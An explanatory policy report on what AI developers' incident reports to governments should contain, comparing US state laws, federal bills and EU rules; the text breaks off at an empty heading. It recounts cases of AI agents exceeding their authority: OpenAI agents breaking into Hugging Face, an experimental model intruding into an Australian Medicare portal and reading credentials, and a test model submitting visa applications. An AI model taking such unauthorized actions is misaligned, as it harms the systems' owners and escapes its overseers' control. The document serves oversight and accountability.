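# What an AI Developer's Incident Report to Government Should Contain

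## What an incident report to government is for

In an AI incident report, a company that develops an AI model tells a government body about a specific harmful or dangerous event involving that model. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long had such reports, but they are new for AI. As late as July 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counted only China and the European Union as requiring them for general-purpose AI, which includes chatbots and other systems that can do many kinds of task. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, and members of the US Congress have introduced two bills that would add a federal requirement.

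The case for requiring incident reports is that developers know far more about their models than governments do and may prefer to keep bad news to themselves. Arnold and Llerena (2026) make this case in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, and add that real incidents can settle disputes about AI risk that argument cannot.

### Who files and who receives

The company that trained the model, which the state laws call a "frontier developer", files the report. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA (2025), *California SB 53 September 2025*, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must report any "critical safety incident", which all three states define in the same words. The term covers tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the trained numerical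 parameters, which are enough to run a copy of the model), resulting in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control over a model, resulting in death or injury; and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer.

The recipient depends on the state. In California, the report goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which runs a confidential online portal. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, from Cal OES, explains that members of the public can use the portal too. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and reports there will go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing. In Illinois, reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General, according to *Edly-Allen's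 landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, from the Illinois Senate Democrats.

Both federal bills would put the Department of Commerce in charge. The AI Incident Reporting Act would have developers report to the Secretary of Commerce. Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, justified it on the grounds that the US government has no formal channel for learning that something has gone wrong. The FRONTIER Act would create an official for the purpose, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists its referral to two House committees. In the European Union, Article 73 of the AI Act sends reports of "serious incidents" to national regulators. Arnold and Llerena expect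 the European AI Office, the European Commission's AI body, to receive safety information as well once enforcement begins.

### How it differs from other documents

Developers already publish many documents about their models, and outsiders send developers reports of faults. An incident report to government overlaps with several of these documents.

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | Subject | When it appears |
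|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | The developer | A government body, usually in confidence | One event | Within hours or days, with later corrections |
| Public post-mortem | The developer, or the victim | Anyone | One event and its lessons | When its author chooses |
| System card | The developer | Anyone | A model, its tests and its risks | At release |
| Flaw report | An outside researcher | Usually the developer | A weakness that may never have caused harm | When the researcher finds it |
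| Press statement | The developer | Journalists and customers | Whatever the company wishes to say | Often the same day |

The system card is the document people most easily mistake for a substitute for an incident report. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a "transparency report" on a new model before or when it deploys the model, and accepts a system card in its place. If a model does damage while its developer is still testing it, no system card exists yet, and the developer may never release the model.

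A post-mortem covers the same ground as an incident report, but the developer decides whether to write one and what to leave out. Arnold and Llerena point out that this is unfair to companies that volunteer information, because they attract more scrutiny than companies that stay quiet. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so a developer can safely describe a weakness it has not yet repaired, which a responsible post-mortem would omit.

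Wei and Heim explain the flaw report by distinguishing issues from incidents. An issue is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a dangerous capability in a model, while an incident is an event that caused harm or could have. Testers find issues by probing a model, but incidents come to light when something happens in real-world use. No law fixes the contents of a press statement, though SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

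### What each reader needs

Suppose a developer tells a state emergency office early one morning that an intruder has copied the weights of one of its models to a rented server. The message includes the server's address, the hosting company's name and the phone number of an engineer who is awake. A duty officer can act on that within the hour. A researcher who reads the same message a year later will learn almost nothing, because it doesn't explain how the intruder got in or which safeguard should have stopped the intrusion. A sixty-page analysis of causes delivered months later would help the researcher, but it would come too late for the duty officer.

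For an immediate response, officials need to know who is in danger, whether the harm is continuing, what they could block or shut down, and whom to call. They can learn the causes later. California's legislature named this purpose in SB 53, whose findings describe timely reporting as the way authorities learn of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The law's ordinary deadline of 15 days from discovery is poorly suited to this purpose. But if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. That authority need not be the state's emergency office. Wei and Heim exclude emergency response from their study of reporting systems because they say it requires a sharply different design.

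Other companies may run the same software or face the same attacker. To warn them, an agency needs enough technical detail for them to check their own systems. This means the product and version at fault and any indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as an address or a file signature, that let others recognise the same attack. The agency does not need the developer's name. The same detail can help another attacker until the flaw is fixed, and Wei and Heim note that sharing information about security vulnerabilities carries risks of this sort. Arnold and Llerena nonetheless want governments to have the power to alert vulnerable companies. SB 53 goes less far. It allows the emergency office and the Attorney General to pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not list other AI developers as recipients.

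People who study incidents to prevent future ones need many reports in the same form, each explaining what caused the incident. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare left incidents unreported and produced data that analysts could not compare. Researchers also need reports of near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% did major harm; another estimate is that there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. Nobody knows whether AI follows the same proportions. If it does, the state laws will collect little of the useful evidence, because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, as Arnold and Llerena point out.

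An enforcement lawyer reads a report to find out whether the developer broke a rule. She needs dates, above all the date of discovery, because California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from it. She also needs to know what the developer's published safety framework promised, and she needs statements definite enough for an investigator to check. Wei and Heim describe what happened when the US road safety regulator left it unclear which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over. The carmakers replied in confusing language and denied that the defects existed, and one of them later recalled its cars for the same defects. Reports to an enforcer can also change conduct. After US states required companies to report data breaches to state Attorneys General, complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average, according to a 2023 study by Kesari that Wei and Heim discuss, possibly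 because the requirement deterred careless practice.

Enforcement and learning conflict, because an engineer who fears a fine writes a shorter account of what went wrong. Wei and Heim found that few systems manage to serve both purposes. American aviation separates them. Staff send voluntary safety reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates them, may not use the reports for enforcement except in certain cases. The scheme has gathered more than two million reports since 1975. But a neutral recipient is not enough to ensure participation, since only 23 of some 800 companies joined a similar scheme that NASA runs for the railways.

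The state AI laws make no such separation. In Illinois, the same report goes to the emergency agency and the Attorney General at the same time. New York's law (*Section 1422 Reporting*, New York State Senate, 2026) requires the receiving office to consider passing reports to the Attorney General. A developer's lawyers will probably edit the passage on causes with the Attorney General in mind.

Lawmakers seldom need the technical details. It helps them more to see patterns over a year or more, described in plain language, with some evidence of whether the law's definitions cover the events that matter. California's emergency office must send the Legislature and the Governor an anonymised, aggregated summary every year from 1 January 2027. New York's office must start a year later and include any changes to the law it recommends. The first summaries may contain very little, because so few companies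 are above the computing threshold and the bar for harm is so high. Arnold and Llerena also worry that incident reports will stay in a state agency with limited authority and never reach the federal government, which would lead the response to any threat to national security.

### The terms

Incident reports borrow much of their vocabulary from computer security. A second invented case, far too small to meet any state law's threshold, illustrates all of these terms. A fraud ring buys a billing company employee's stolen password, logs in to the company's account with an AI developer, and has the model write thousands of false invoices.

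The ring is the threat actor, the person, group or system whose actions caused or attempted the harm. Attribution is the judgement of who the threat actor is, together with the evidence for it and the confidence it deserves. The stolen login is the attack vector, the route by which the threat actor reached or misused the system. The vulnerability is that the account accepted a password with no second check. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit, whether or not anyone has. A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent, detect, limit or stop harm. The developer's safeguard was a monitoring program that flags sudden jumps in use, but the developer had exempted business accounts to reduce false alarms, and the fraud ran for nine days.

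"Cause" covers both root causes and contributing factors. A root cause is a factor without which the incident would not have happened and whose removal would prevent a repeat. The password-only login was a root cause because the ring could not have entered without it, and a second check would stop another ring from getting in the same way. A contributing factor makes an incident more likely or worse but is not enough to cause it. The exemption from monitoring was a contributing factor because it gave the ring nine days to operate.

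Context means the circumstances around the event, including which version of the model was running, what task it was doing, what instructions it had, and which protections were on or off. It helps show whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, in July 2026, many of the questions outside experts asked were about context. Arnold and Llerena repeat several from the researcher Stephen Casper, including what prompts and incentives the agents had and how much their safeguards differed from those of public models.

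Readers often confuse a vulnerability, which is a weakness that exists whether or not anyone exploits it, with a safeguard failure, which happens when a protection isn't working at the time it is needed. For example, a model that gives dangerous instructions whenever the request is framed as a story has a vulnerability. Suppose its developer also runs a classifier, a second program that screens the model's answers, but has left it off for one group of customers. If one of those customers obtains the instructions, the inactive classifier is a safeguard failure.

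The developer fixes the vulnerability by changing the model and the safeguard failure by turning the classifier on. Other developers need to know about the vulnerability because their models may share it, but the classifier setting concerns only this company. Sometimes one defect involves both a vulnerability and a safeguard failure. For example, a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model away from outside systems, is a safeguard, but it may contain an unnoticed software flaw. If a model escapes through that flaw, a full report records the flaw as a vulnerability and the escape as a safeguard failure.

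Wei and Heim use "vulnerability" more narrowly, for weaknesses that outsiders can exploit, and call other dangerous conditions hazards. That usage is awkward when the model itself exploits the weakness.

### Three kinds of incident

The same fields have to fit three different kinds of event. In the first, outsiders misuse a model. Wei and Heim's examples include a $25.6 million financial scam and help with planning attacks with explosives. In the second, someone attacks the developer, such as by stealing a model's weights or secretly altering them. The third needs no hostile person, because the model itself does something that neither its developer nor its user permitted, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. SB 53 covers the three unevenly. It has one category for weights and two for models that escape control or deceive their developers, but it covers misuse by outsiders only when harm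 results from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. One event can also be of two kinds. A thief who steals the weights and runs the copy to defraud people has both attacked the developer and misused the model, so the report needs separate entries under attack vector for how the thief got into the company and how the copy was used.

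## What current laws and bills require a report to say

A developer can satisfy any of the three state laws without telling the government who caused an incident, how they did it or which safeguard failed. A bill in the US House of Representatives would require those details. A voluntary European code of practice requires its signatories to report some of them. In the table, "No" means the text does not name that field, although a developer can always volunteer the information.

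| Instrument | Date | Description | Threat actor | Vector or vulnerability | Safeguard failure | Cause | Harm | Response | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Of the incident | Short statement, and why it qualifies | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Of the incident | Short statement, and why it qualifies | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
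| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Of the incident | Short statement, and why it qualifies | No | No | No | No | No | No | On the form only |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Of the incident | Only why it qualifies | Left to regulation | Left to regulation | Left to regulation | Left to regulation | Left to regulation | Left to regulation | Yes |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Of discovery | Detailed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Implications for security and safety | In later reports | No |
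| EU Code of Practice and Commission template (voluntary) | Start and end | Chain of events | No | Inputs to the model | Yes | Root cause analysis | Yes, with victims | Yes, with advice to authorities | No |

### The state laws

Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, directs the emergency office to set up a reporting mechanism that must include four items: the date of the critical safety incident, the reasons it qualifies as one, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was related to internal use of a frontier model. Internal use means a developer's use of its own model inside the company, including tests before release.

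To explain why an event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a developer has to match it to one of the four categories. Most of these require actual harm, so the explanation will usually show that someone died or was injured, but the law doesn't require the number of victims.

The question about internal use matters because outsiders may never notice an incident inside the company. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, also send the emergency office a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. If an incident began inside the company, an official can check these summaries to see whether the developer had anticipated the danger.

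Suppose a contractor copies a model's weights and sells them to someone who uses the copy to shut down a hospital's computers, and two patients die. The developer could give California the date, cite the category for theft of weights resulting in death, state that the incident did not involve internal use, and add one sentence: "A contractor copied a model's weights, and a criminal later used the copy in a fatal attack on a hospital." That appears to meet the statute. The emergency office would not learn which model it was, how the contractor got the weights, or whether the copy was still running. If the developer finds out more, it may amend the report but doesn't have to.

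The form on the state's reporting portal may have questions beyond the four items in the statute. Cal OES's public page lists the two kinds of report that developers can submit through the portal, critical safety incidents and summaries of internal-use risk, but does not show the form. The statute describes a mechanism that "includes" the four items, which seems to set a minimum. However, the only express power to make regulations that the same section gives the office is for recognising equivalent federal rules, so a developer that left an extra question blank could fairly argue that it had broken no law.

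The New York State Senate's published text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) lists the same four items in the same words. The state's office may have more room to add to them, because the act has a separate section on rulemaking authority.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review (2026). Many of its duties begin only in 2028, but the reporting section has no later date, so the duty to report incidents appears to start in 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* requires the reporting mechanism to include the same four items as California's, but the paragraph that obliges developers to report lists only three of them and omits internal use. The omission may be a drafting error, but a developer could cite it as a reason not to report an accident in its own laboratory.

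Illinois requires each large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement, separate from any incident report, and renew it every year. The statement includes contact details for three people, so an emergency official could find a phone number there if the incident report lacked one. Smaller frontier developers don't have to file the statement, and the law's fines for failing to report an incident apply only to large developers.

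### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan lists as H.R. 9925, would require even fewer items in an incident report than the states do. A developer would have to give the date, the reason the event is a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use, but not a statement of what happened. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could add fields by regulation but wouldn't have to. The bill sets a 180-day deadline for rules on three other subjects, including the licensing of outside assessors, but no deadline for rules on the contents of incident reports.

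The bill could also displace the longer lists. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would bar states from imposing new incident-reporting obligations on developers for catastrophic risk. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the bill targets. If Congress passed the bill and the Under Secretary wrote no further rule, developers would have to complete three fields instead of four.

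The bill would, however, cover more incidents. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model would both count even if they harmed nobody. In a press release from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's lead sponsor, co-sponsor Rep. Erin Houchin said that an AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment, and that this kind of incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The Under Secretary would learn from the three compulsory fields that a breakout had happened and on what date, but not how the model got out or what it reached.

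### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Of the six lists, only the one in Rep. Moran's bill, H.R. 9477, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), includes the threat actor or the attack vector. Subsection (c)(3) lists five items, (A) to (E), for the first report and every later one. The developer must supply each item where it applies and as far as it knows the answer.

Item (A) is a description of "the relevant incident, behavior, or capability". The wording is broad because the bill covers much more than harmful events. A developer would have to report a model's attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, theft of model weights, attempted thefts with a credible chance of success, and events that would probably have caused serious harm if luck had not prevented it. It would also have to report certain abilities that nobody has misused, such as an ability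 to speed up serious cyberattacks or help people build chemical or biological weapons. Elsewhere the bill requires the description to be "detailed", whereas the state laws require a short one.

Item (B) is the date, or approximate period, of the developer's discovery, while the state laws require the date of the incident. The Secretary of Commerce could use the discovery date to check whether the developer met the bill's seven-day deadline. To work out how long the danger went unnoticed, the Secretary would also need the date of the incident. The bill has no separate item for that date, so it would have to appear in the general description.

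Item (C) is the one that goes beyond the state lists. It covers any "known or suspected threat actor, attack vector, system vulnerability, safeguard failure", together with other causal or contextual information that is relevant. Four points about this wording affect what a developer would have to write:

- A suspicion is enough. A developer that thinks a former employee took the weights, but can't prove it, would have to report the suspicion.
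- The word "other" before "relevant causal or contextual information" implies that the four named things are examples of causes and context. A developer could not leave out a cause merely because it fits none of the four, such as a rushed test schedule.
- The bill defines "model weights" and "covered model" but none of the four terms. A developer would have to decide for itself whether a model acting on its own is a threat actor, unless the Secretary issued guidance.
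- The item covers what the developer knows or suspects. It doesn't require an investigation, so a developer that never looked into the cause would have little to report.

Item (C) would be nearly empty in many reports about capabilities. For example, if testers find that a model can help design a toxin, no attack has occurred yet, so the useful content would be in the description.

Item (D) is any "known or reasonably suspected implication" for national security or public safety. This is the closest the bill comes to requiring a description of harm, and it includes harm that hasn't happened yet. It doesn't specifically require the developer to identify victims or count losses. It would probably matter most to Congress, because the Secretary would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of any report of an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm.

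Item (E) is whatever other information the Secretary decides to require.

The bill leaves the Secretary many other decisions. Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to set the thresholds that determine which developers and models the Act covers, and no company would have to report until those are set. The Secretary would also issue guidelines, could add new kinds of reportable event and could shorten the seven-day deadline for first reports. Any regulations would have to describe clearly the categories of information that developers must report and, as far as practicable, avoid "undue reporting burden". A later Secretary could therefore require a long form or a fairly short one under the same statute.

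H.R. 9477, a bill introduced in June 2026, binds nobody unless Congress enacts it. If it became law, it would add to the state laws because it has no clause that displaces them. A developer might then have to report one event to the Secretary and to three states. But each state lets a developer comply by meeting a federal reporting rule that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter. California could plausibly designate the bill, since its seven-day deadline is shorter than California's 15 days. Designation would be harder in New York and Illinois, which allow only 72 hours. Illinois also requires that the federal law mandate independent audits, which the bill does not do.

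### The European list

The European Union has the longest list. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the European AI Office. The article refers only to "relevant information" and possible corrective measures. A Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, gives the details. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal, says the Code is voluntary but the Commission regards it as an adequate way to show compliance.

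Commitment 9 of the Code, in the text at *AI Act Documents*, has nine items. In the hospital case, a developer that had signed the Code would give the start and end dates, the harm and its victims, and the chain of events from the contractor's access through the sale to the attack. It would name the model and describe the material showing the model's involvement. It would also explain what it had done in response and recommend what the authorities should do, such as asking a hosting company to shut down the stolen copy. None of the American lists includes such a recommendation, though officials could use it immediately.

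All of that belongs in the initial report. The developer must also provide two items that can wait for later reports. The first is a root cause analysis, which describes the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any safeguard that failed or that someone bypassed. The second is any related patterns that the developer's monitoring has found, such as data on near misses. Signatories promise to investigate causes and effects, which Moran's bill does not require. The amount of detail depends on the severity of the incident.

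The European list also has gaps. It doesn't include the threat actor, although the chain of events would normally reveal one. The root cause item focuses on the model's outputs, which suits a case where a user tricks a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions. It fits the hospital case poorly, because the developer can't see the outputs of a stolen copy and the most important cause is how the company controlled its contractor's access. A careful developer would explain those access controls under the chain of events, but a less careful one could write a root cause analysis that never mentioned them.

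The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, and its fields follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to act legal, one would expect the template to have a field for the report's status (initial, intermediate or final), which suggests that it lacks one. That would be a small but irritating omission, because the Code requires updates at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and officials need to know which version is current.

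### Short lists and long lists

California's legislature meant SB 53 to be a light law. It followed SB 1047, a broader bill on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls the new bill "much narrower" and lists the changes that the bill's supporters accepted to meet opposition. They dropped a requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that cause actual harm. The four reporting items aren't among these concessions, so the list may have been short from the start.

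Speed is the best argument for a short list. Three days after an incident, a developer may not know how an intruder got in, and a form with a box for every cause encourages it to wait or guess. An engineer can write a date and two plain sentences in ten minutes. A short form also costs little to complete, which matters because California's duty to report applies to every developer above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue. Finally, a legislature can't easily revise a list in a statute, and lawmakers in 2025 had seen very few of the incidents they were writing about. An agency could adjust its form every year as it learned which questions produce useful answers.

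These arguments support a short first report, but they don't justify never requiring the rest. In all three states, the first report may be the only one because amendments are optional. Neither the reporting sections of the state laws nor those of the FRONTIER Act give agencies the power to demand answers to follow-up questions. Moran's bill would let the Secretary subpoena people and records, but only to establish whether a developer has complied with the Act. The scope for rulemaking is also narrower than the argument suggests. California's section gives no express power to add fields, and the FRONTIER Act would let an official add them but not require it.

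Short lists also produce reports that are hard to compare, the same problem CSET found with voluntary reporting in healthcare. On the page introducing its portal, Cal OES calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the main item on the list is a free-form statement. One developer might describe the safeguards that failed, while another might describe only the damage. If Cal OES wanted to know how many incidents involved a missing access control, it could count only those where the developer chose to mention it.

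A long list of required contents also gives companies a reason to keep evidence, because they expect to have to explain which inputs and outputs led to an incident. act legal reports the Commission's view that information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered, and that much of it may already have been lost or overwritten by the time the provider discovers the incident. The Code also requires signatories to keep their incident documentation for at least five years. A developer that owes only a short statement has less reason to keep detailed logs, and might be unable to determine the cause if an agency asked for it six months later.

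Long lists of required items also give a developer's lawyers more to edit, which may delay the report. The European arrangement seems better because it reduces this problem by postponing the root cause analysis, but it is too new to have been tested much, and it binds only companies that sign. The states could easily do the same by keeping their four items for the first report and requiring a second report on causes once the developer has investigated.

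### The White House statement

The US federal government has announced a reporting requirement without settling what a report should contain. On 9 October 2026, Axios described a statement from the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump had created five days earlier to coordinate AI policy. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.) According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), which relays the Axios account, the Force told all AI companies that they must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models, and called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step.

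The announcement followed a disclosure by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. On 8 October the company told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 applications for non-immigrant visas through a public form on the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. A department official said the department had processed none of the applications and that the model had compromised no agency systems. In a report published the next day, Anthropic confirmed several incidents without naming the systems involved. The company also told the Force that the activity had stopped.

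The California law probably wouldn't cover the visa applications, since they injured nobody and there is no public sign that the model was deceiving Anthropic. If a state received a report, "a model submitted 20 visa applications during testing" would be enough for the short statement. Moran's bill might cover the case as an attempt to gain unauthorised access, though this is doubtful because anyone can fill in the form. If it did, item (B) would require the date Anthropic discovered the applications, which Aydogan's account does not give. That date matters because about five months passed between the first application and the disclosure. Item (C) would require Anthropic to describe any safeguard that should have kept a model under test away from a live government website.

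According to Aydogan, the Force did not specify penalties or any means of enforcement. Aydogan's account also mentions no deadline, definition of a security incident or list of what a notice must contain. Without these, a company can't tell whether a model's harmless use of a public web form counts as an incident, or whether a phone call to the affected agency is enough.

In a television interview on 17 October, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the Force, said he wants a timely and comprehensive reporting process through which companies and federal agencies can identify harms and coordinate their responses (MeriTalk, 2026). He cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, which suggests that the obligation announced eight days earlier was not yet a working rule. He had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, patch its systems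 and prevent a repeat. He also rejected the idea that an AI system's autonomy excuses its developer: "If your product does that, you are responsible." The Force has 120 days to send the president its recommendations, so they are due around the start of February 2027, a month after the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

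## The basic facts: dates, model, harm and response

Before explaining why an incident happened, a report has to establish when it happened, which model was involved, what harm resulted and what the developer has done about it. An intrusion into an Australian government website in 2026 shows how much can go wrong in reporting even these basic facts.

That June, an experimental OpenAI model was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), the model had trouble getting the figures and broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The site belongs to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare public health insurance scheme. The site holds aggregate statistics, and the agency handles individual claims on separate systems.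 OpenAI found the intrusion in August and emailed Services Australia about it in September.

### Four dates

A report needs at least four dates.

| Date | Meaning | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The first unauthorised act | 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia) |
| End | The last unauthorised act, or "continuing" | OpenAI reported no evidence of lasting access |
| Discovery | Someone at the developer first learned of the event | 11 August |
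| Judged reportable | The developer concluded that it had to tell a government | Between 11 August and 10 September |

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) is a timeline based on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. It puts the intrusion at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time. The date was still 18 June in the United States, which probably explains why other accounts use that date. A report should give the time zone, because a few hours can decide whether a company has met a 72-hour deadline.

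OpenAI discovered the intrusion only when it reviewed billions of earlier training and evaluation runs, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, 54 days after the intrusion. OpenAI took another 30 days to send its email.

A form with only one date hides at least one of these delays. The AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page lists the case under 18 June 2026, which doesn't show that the intrusion went unnoticed for almost eight weeks. An official who had only the incident date, as under the state laws, could work out that the report arrived 84 days later, but not how many of those days passed before OpenAI discovered the intrusion. If she had only the discovery date, as under Rep. Moran's bill, she would see the 30 days of slow reporting but could miss the 54 days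 before discovery. She needs to know which step was slow because better monitoring would speed up detection, while a firm deadline would speed up reporting.

"Discovery" also needs a definition. A developer could date discovery from the first automated alert, the first time an employee read the record, or the end of an internal investigation, and these may be weeks apart. The day an employee first recognised the activity as unauthorised seems the fairest choice, as long as the report mentions any earlier alert that staff ignored. The report should also say whether the developer found out through its own monitoring, a later audit, or a call from the victim.

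### Which date starts the clock

The 15-day deadline in California's law and the seven-day deadline in Moran's bill both run from discovery. Neither applied to the Medicare case, and California's law probably wouldn't cover it anyway because nobody was hurt. If they had applied, the deadline would have been 26 August under California's law and 18 August under Moran's bill. Both dates are before 1 September, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles. Critics have faulted the company for not raising the intrusion at that meeting, according to HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's coverage.

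Under other laws, the deadline runs from a later point. A 2022 US law on cyber attacks against critical infrastructure gives a company 72 hours from when it "reasonably believes" that an attack has occurred, so engineers have time to rule out a false alarm. US securities rules give a listed company four business days from when it decides that a cyber incident is material to investors. The rules also require it to decide without unreasonable delay, because it could otherwise postpone the decision indefinitely.

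Some duties have no fixed period. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to inform the authorities "promptly" when they detect illegal content or misuse, and its rules on deepfakes use the word "timely", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). A regulator who wants to show that a company reported late under such wording needs all four dates, because she has to argue about what the company knew and when.

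The fourth date, when the developer judged the event reportable, matters most where the law is unclear. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers it "far from clear" whether the Hugging Face breach triggered the three state reporting laws. A company could honestly spend a week on that question, or take a month for convenience. An official can only ask why the decision took that long if the report includes both the discovery date and the decision date.

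If the reporting deadline runs from discovery, a developer can also avoid triggering it by never reviewing its logs. By reviewing old runs, OpenAI took on an obligation, at least a moral one, that a company that didn't look would have avoided. The deadline can't run from the incident itself, because developers can't report what they don't know about. Requiring every report to include the date the incident began would at least make slow detection visible afterwards.

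### Which model

In the passages of the September email that journalists have published, OpenAI calls the intruder "an OpenAI model". It later described the model as experimental and internal, and Information Age reported that it lacked the safeguards typical of public models. These details matter to the recipient because any customer might repeat the intrusion if the model were public, whereas OpenAI could end the danger by itself if no one else could run it.

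A product name isn't enough to identify the model. OpenAI, for example, can change the model behind ChatGPT without changing the product's name. Customers of one product may get different models or filters, and other companies may sell products under other names that run on the same model. If a developer reports only the name of a chatbot that helped someone plan a poisoning, the agency can't warn a company whose homework app uses the same model. An unreleased model may have no public name.

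The model field should therefore contain:

- **The version and checkpoint.** A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. A model's behaviour can change as training continues, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an event unless the developer has identified and kept the right copy.
- **Its status.** The developer should state whether the model was in training, under evaluation, in internal use or on public release, and who had access to it.
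- **Which safeguards were on.** This can be a plain list of the refusal training, classifiers, network restrictions and monitoring in place at the time. Whether any of them failed is a separate question.
- **Whether copies are still running.** A developer may have many copies of one model at work on different tasks, and stopping the one that caused the incident doesn't stop the others.

A developer can usually provide all of these facts on the first day, because they come from its own records and don't require an explanation of what went wrong.

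### What harm

According to Wei and Heim, an AI incident can harm people and their rights, property, infrastructure, the environment and the public interest. These categories work well as prompts for the harm field. Under each one, the developer should separate past, continuing and possible future harm, because the recipient will respond differently to each.

In the Medicare case, the actual harm was modest. The model read internal files, got a list of others and created a small test file on a government server. Services Australia had to carry out a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor.

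Continuing harm was harder to judge, partly because OpenAI's account changed. In the email of 10 September, the company wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials (passwords and keys). Eighteen days later it published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). By then, Anews reported, OpenAI said that the model had accessed credentials, but that it still had no evidence of access to individual patient records. An agency should replace its credentials at once if an intruder has seen them, but anyone who relied on the email had less reason to do so.

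"No evidence" is a weak statement unless the reader knows how thoroughly the developer looked, so a report should state which logs the developer has checked, what period they cover and what the developer hasn't examined yet. "We have reviewed the model's commands but not the contents of the files it opened" would be an honest first answer, and the victim would know to assume the worst about the files.

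The potential harm was larger than the actual harm. The model was looking for data on skin medicines, but until Services Australia fixed the weakness, anyone else who found it could have used it, including people who intended harm. The developer should also address national security and public safety, even when the risk is low. The useful facts about the portal were that it held only aggregate data and was separate from the claims systems. If it had shared a network with those systems, the same intrusion would have deserved a much more urgent report.

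Each affected party needs its own entry. OpenAI's apology covered four Australian bodies: Services Australia, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, the Victorian health department and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The company later added a fifth, the wildfire history service of the New South Wales parks agency, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI's AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. The models' actions varied between agencies. In the Victorian case they used an exposed access key to retrieve configuration information and survey statistics, while at the Institute of Health and Welfare they failed to get past the access controls. A single summary such as "no personal data accessed" would hide these differences, and an agency with an exposed key has a security problem to fix even if nobody's privacy was harmed.

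### Two model forms

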